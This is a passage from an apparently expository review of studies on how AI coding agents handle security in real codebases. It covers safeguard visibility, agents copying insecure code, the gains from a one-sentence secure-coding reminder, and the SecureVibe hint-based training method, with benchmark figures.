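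The effect was smaller across the benchmark. Withholding a project's safeguard, the code that defines or enforces its security policy, lowered the rate of code that was both working and secure by up to 8.1 points. Security-themed code from an unrelated project had almost no effect, so the models weren't simply responding to a hint that security mattered. Methods that selected code to help the program work raised P by up to 8.2 points, but they raised the working-and-secure rate by no more than 3.7 points, which wasn't significant.

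Most projects are too large to show the model in full. The median project was about 1.1 million tokens, and only 6% of projects would fit into a 128,000-token context. Agents that search the code themselves often miss the relevant safeguard. In 1,305 recorded sessions, they saw it only 27% to 36% of the time. A rule that names the right function could direct them to it. But the models in the main experiment were given code rather than a written rule, and they answered at once instead of working through a long session, so the benefit of such rules in ordinary use is still a guess.

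Agents can also copy insecure code that is already in a project. When Yu and colleagues inserted one insecure example, the share of programs that worked but could be attacked rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the agent could also see the safeguard. For 74 of the 145 tasks, the project already contained insecure code of this kind. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies the same danger by giving agents identical tasks in projects where similar code elsewhere is more secure or less secure. A project library should therefore identify which function to copy, and the team would do well to repair the insecure ones, since an agent may imitate whichever it finds first.

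### Gains without project rules

General guidance can help in whole projects, even though PRECEPT's libraries failed on SusVibes. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, J rose from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, and neither model produced less working code. GPT-5.6-Sol gained even more. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved, from 18.0% to 19.1%.

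This result suggests that distance between the instructions and the edits isn't the full explanation. The sentence appeared only once, in the task statement, and the agents could take up to 500 turns afterwards, so it was as far from most edits as PRECEPT's library, though much shorter. The studies don't contradict each other, because the models here were much stronger than the small Qwen3.6 that Guo and colleagues used, and the tasks were different. Nobody has tested whether a library like PRECEPT's would add anything for a strong model in a real project.

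The same experiment is evidence that agents need knowledge of the project. With the reminder, the three models that improved wrote secure code for about half of the tasks on memory safety, file paths and deserialization. They still did so for almost none of the tasks on exposing private information or sending requests to forbidden addresses, where the defence depends on an unstated policy.

Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on the next, even in the same project. Without the reminder, the best model secured 25.1% of tasks but avoided the same vulnerability at all three task sizes in only 12% of cases. A team that tests a new rule by having the agent fill in one function should repeat the test on a whole file before relying on the rule.

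Another approach changes the model instead of its instructions. In SecureVibe, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B using hints about the vulnerability that would not be available after training. The model first attempts a task without the hints. A copy of the same model, given the hints, then assigns a probability to each next word of that attempt, and training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. The aim is for the model to act as if it had read the hints, so that it doesn't depend on opening a separate document.

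On 78 SusVibes tasks with weakness types absent from training, the share of tasks where the code both worked and was secure (J) rose significantly, from 7.7% to 19.2%. Part of this improvement came from the model getting more features to work, since the share of tasks with working code (P) also rose, from 20.5% to 38.5%. The secure share of working code rose from about 38% to 50%. On another set of 100 tasks from real projects, J rose only two points, from 13.3% to 15.3%. An earlier recipe that trained the model only on secure solutions had lowered it to 9.3%.

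This kind of training requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a hosted model such as GPT-5.6-Sol don't have. It also can't supply facts that were never in the training data. A trained agent may be more likely to check who should be allowed to amend a patient's record, but it still has to find that information in the project.
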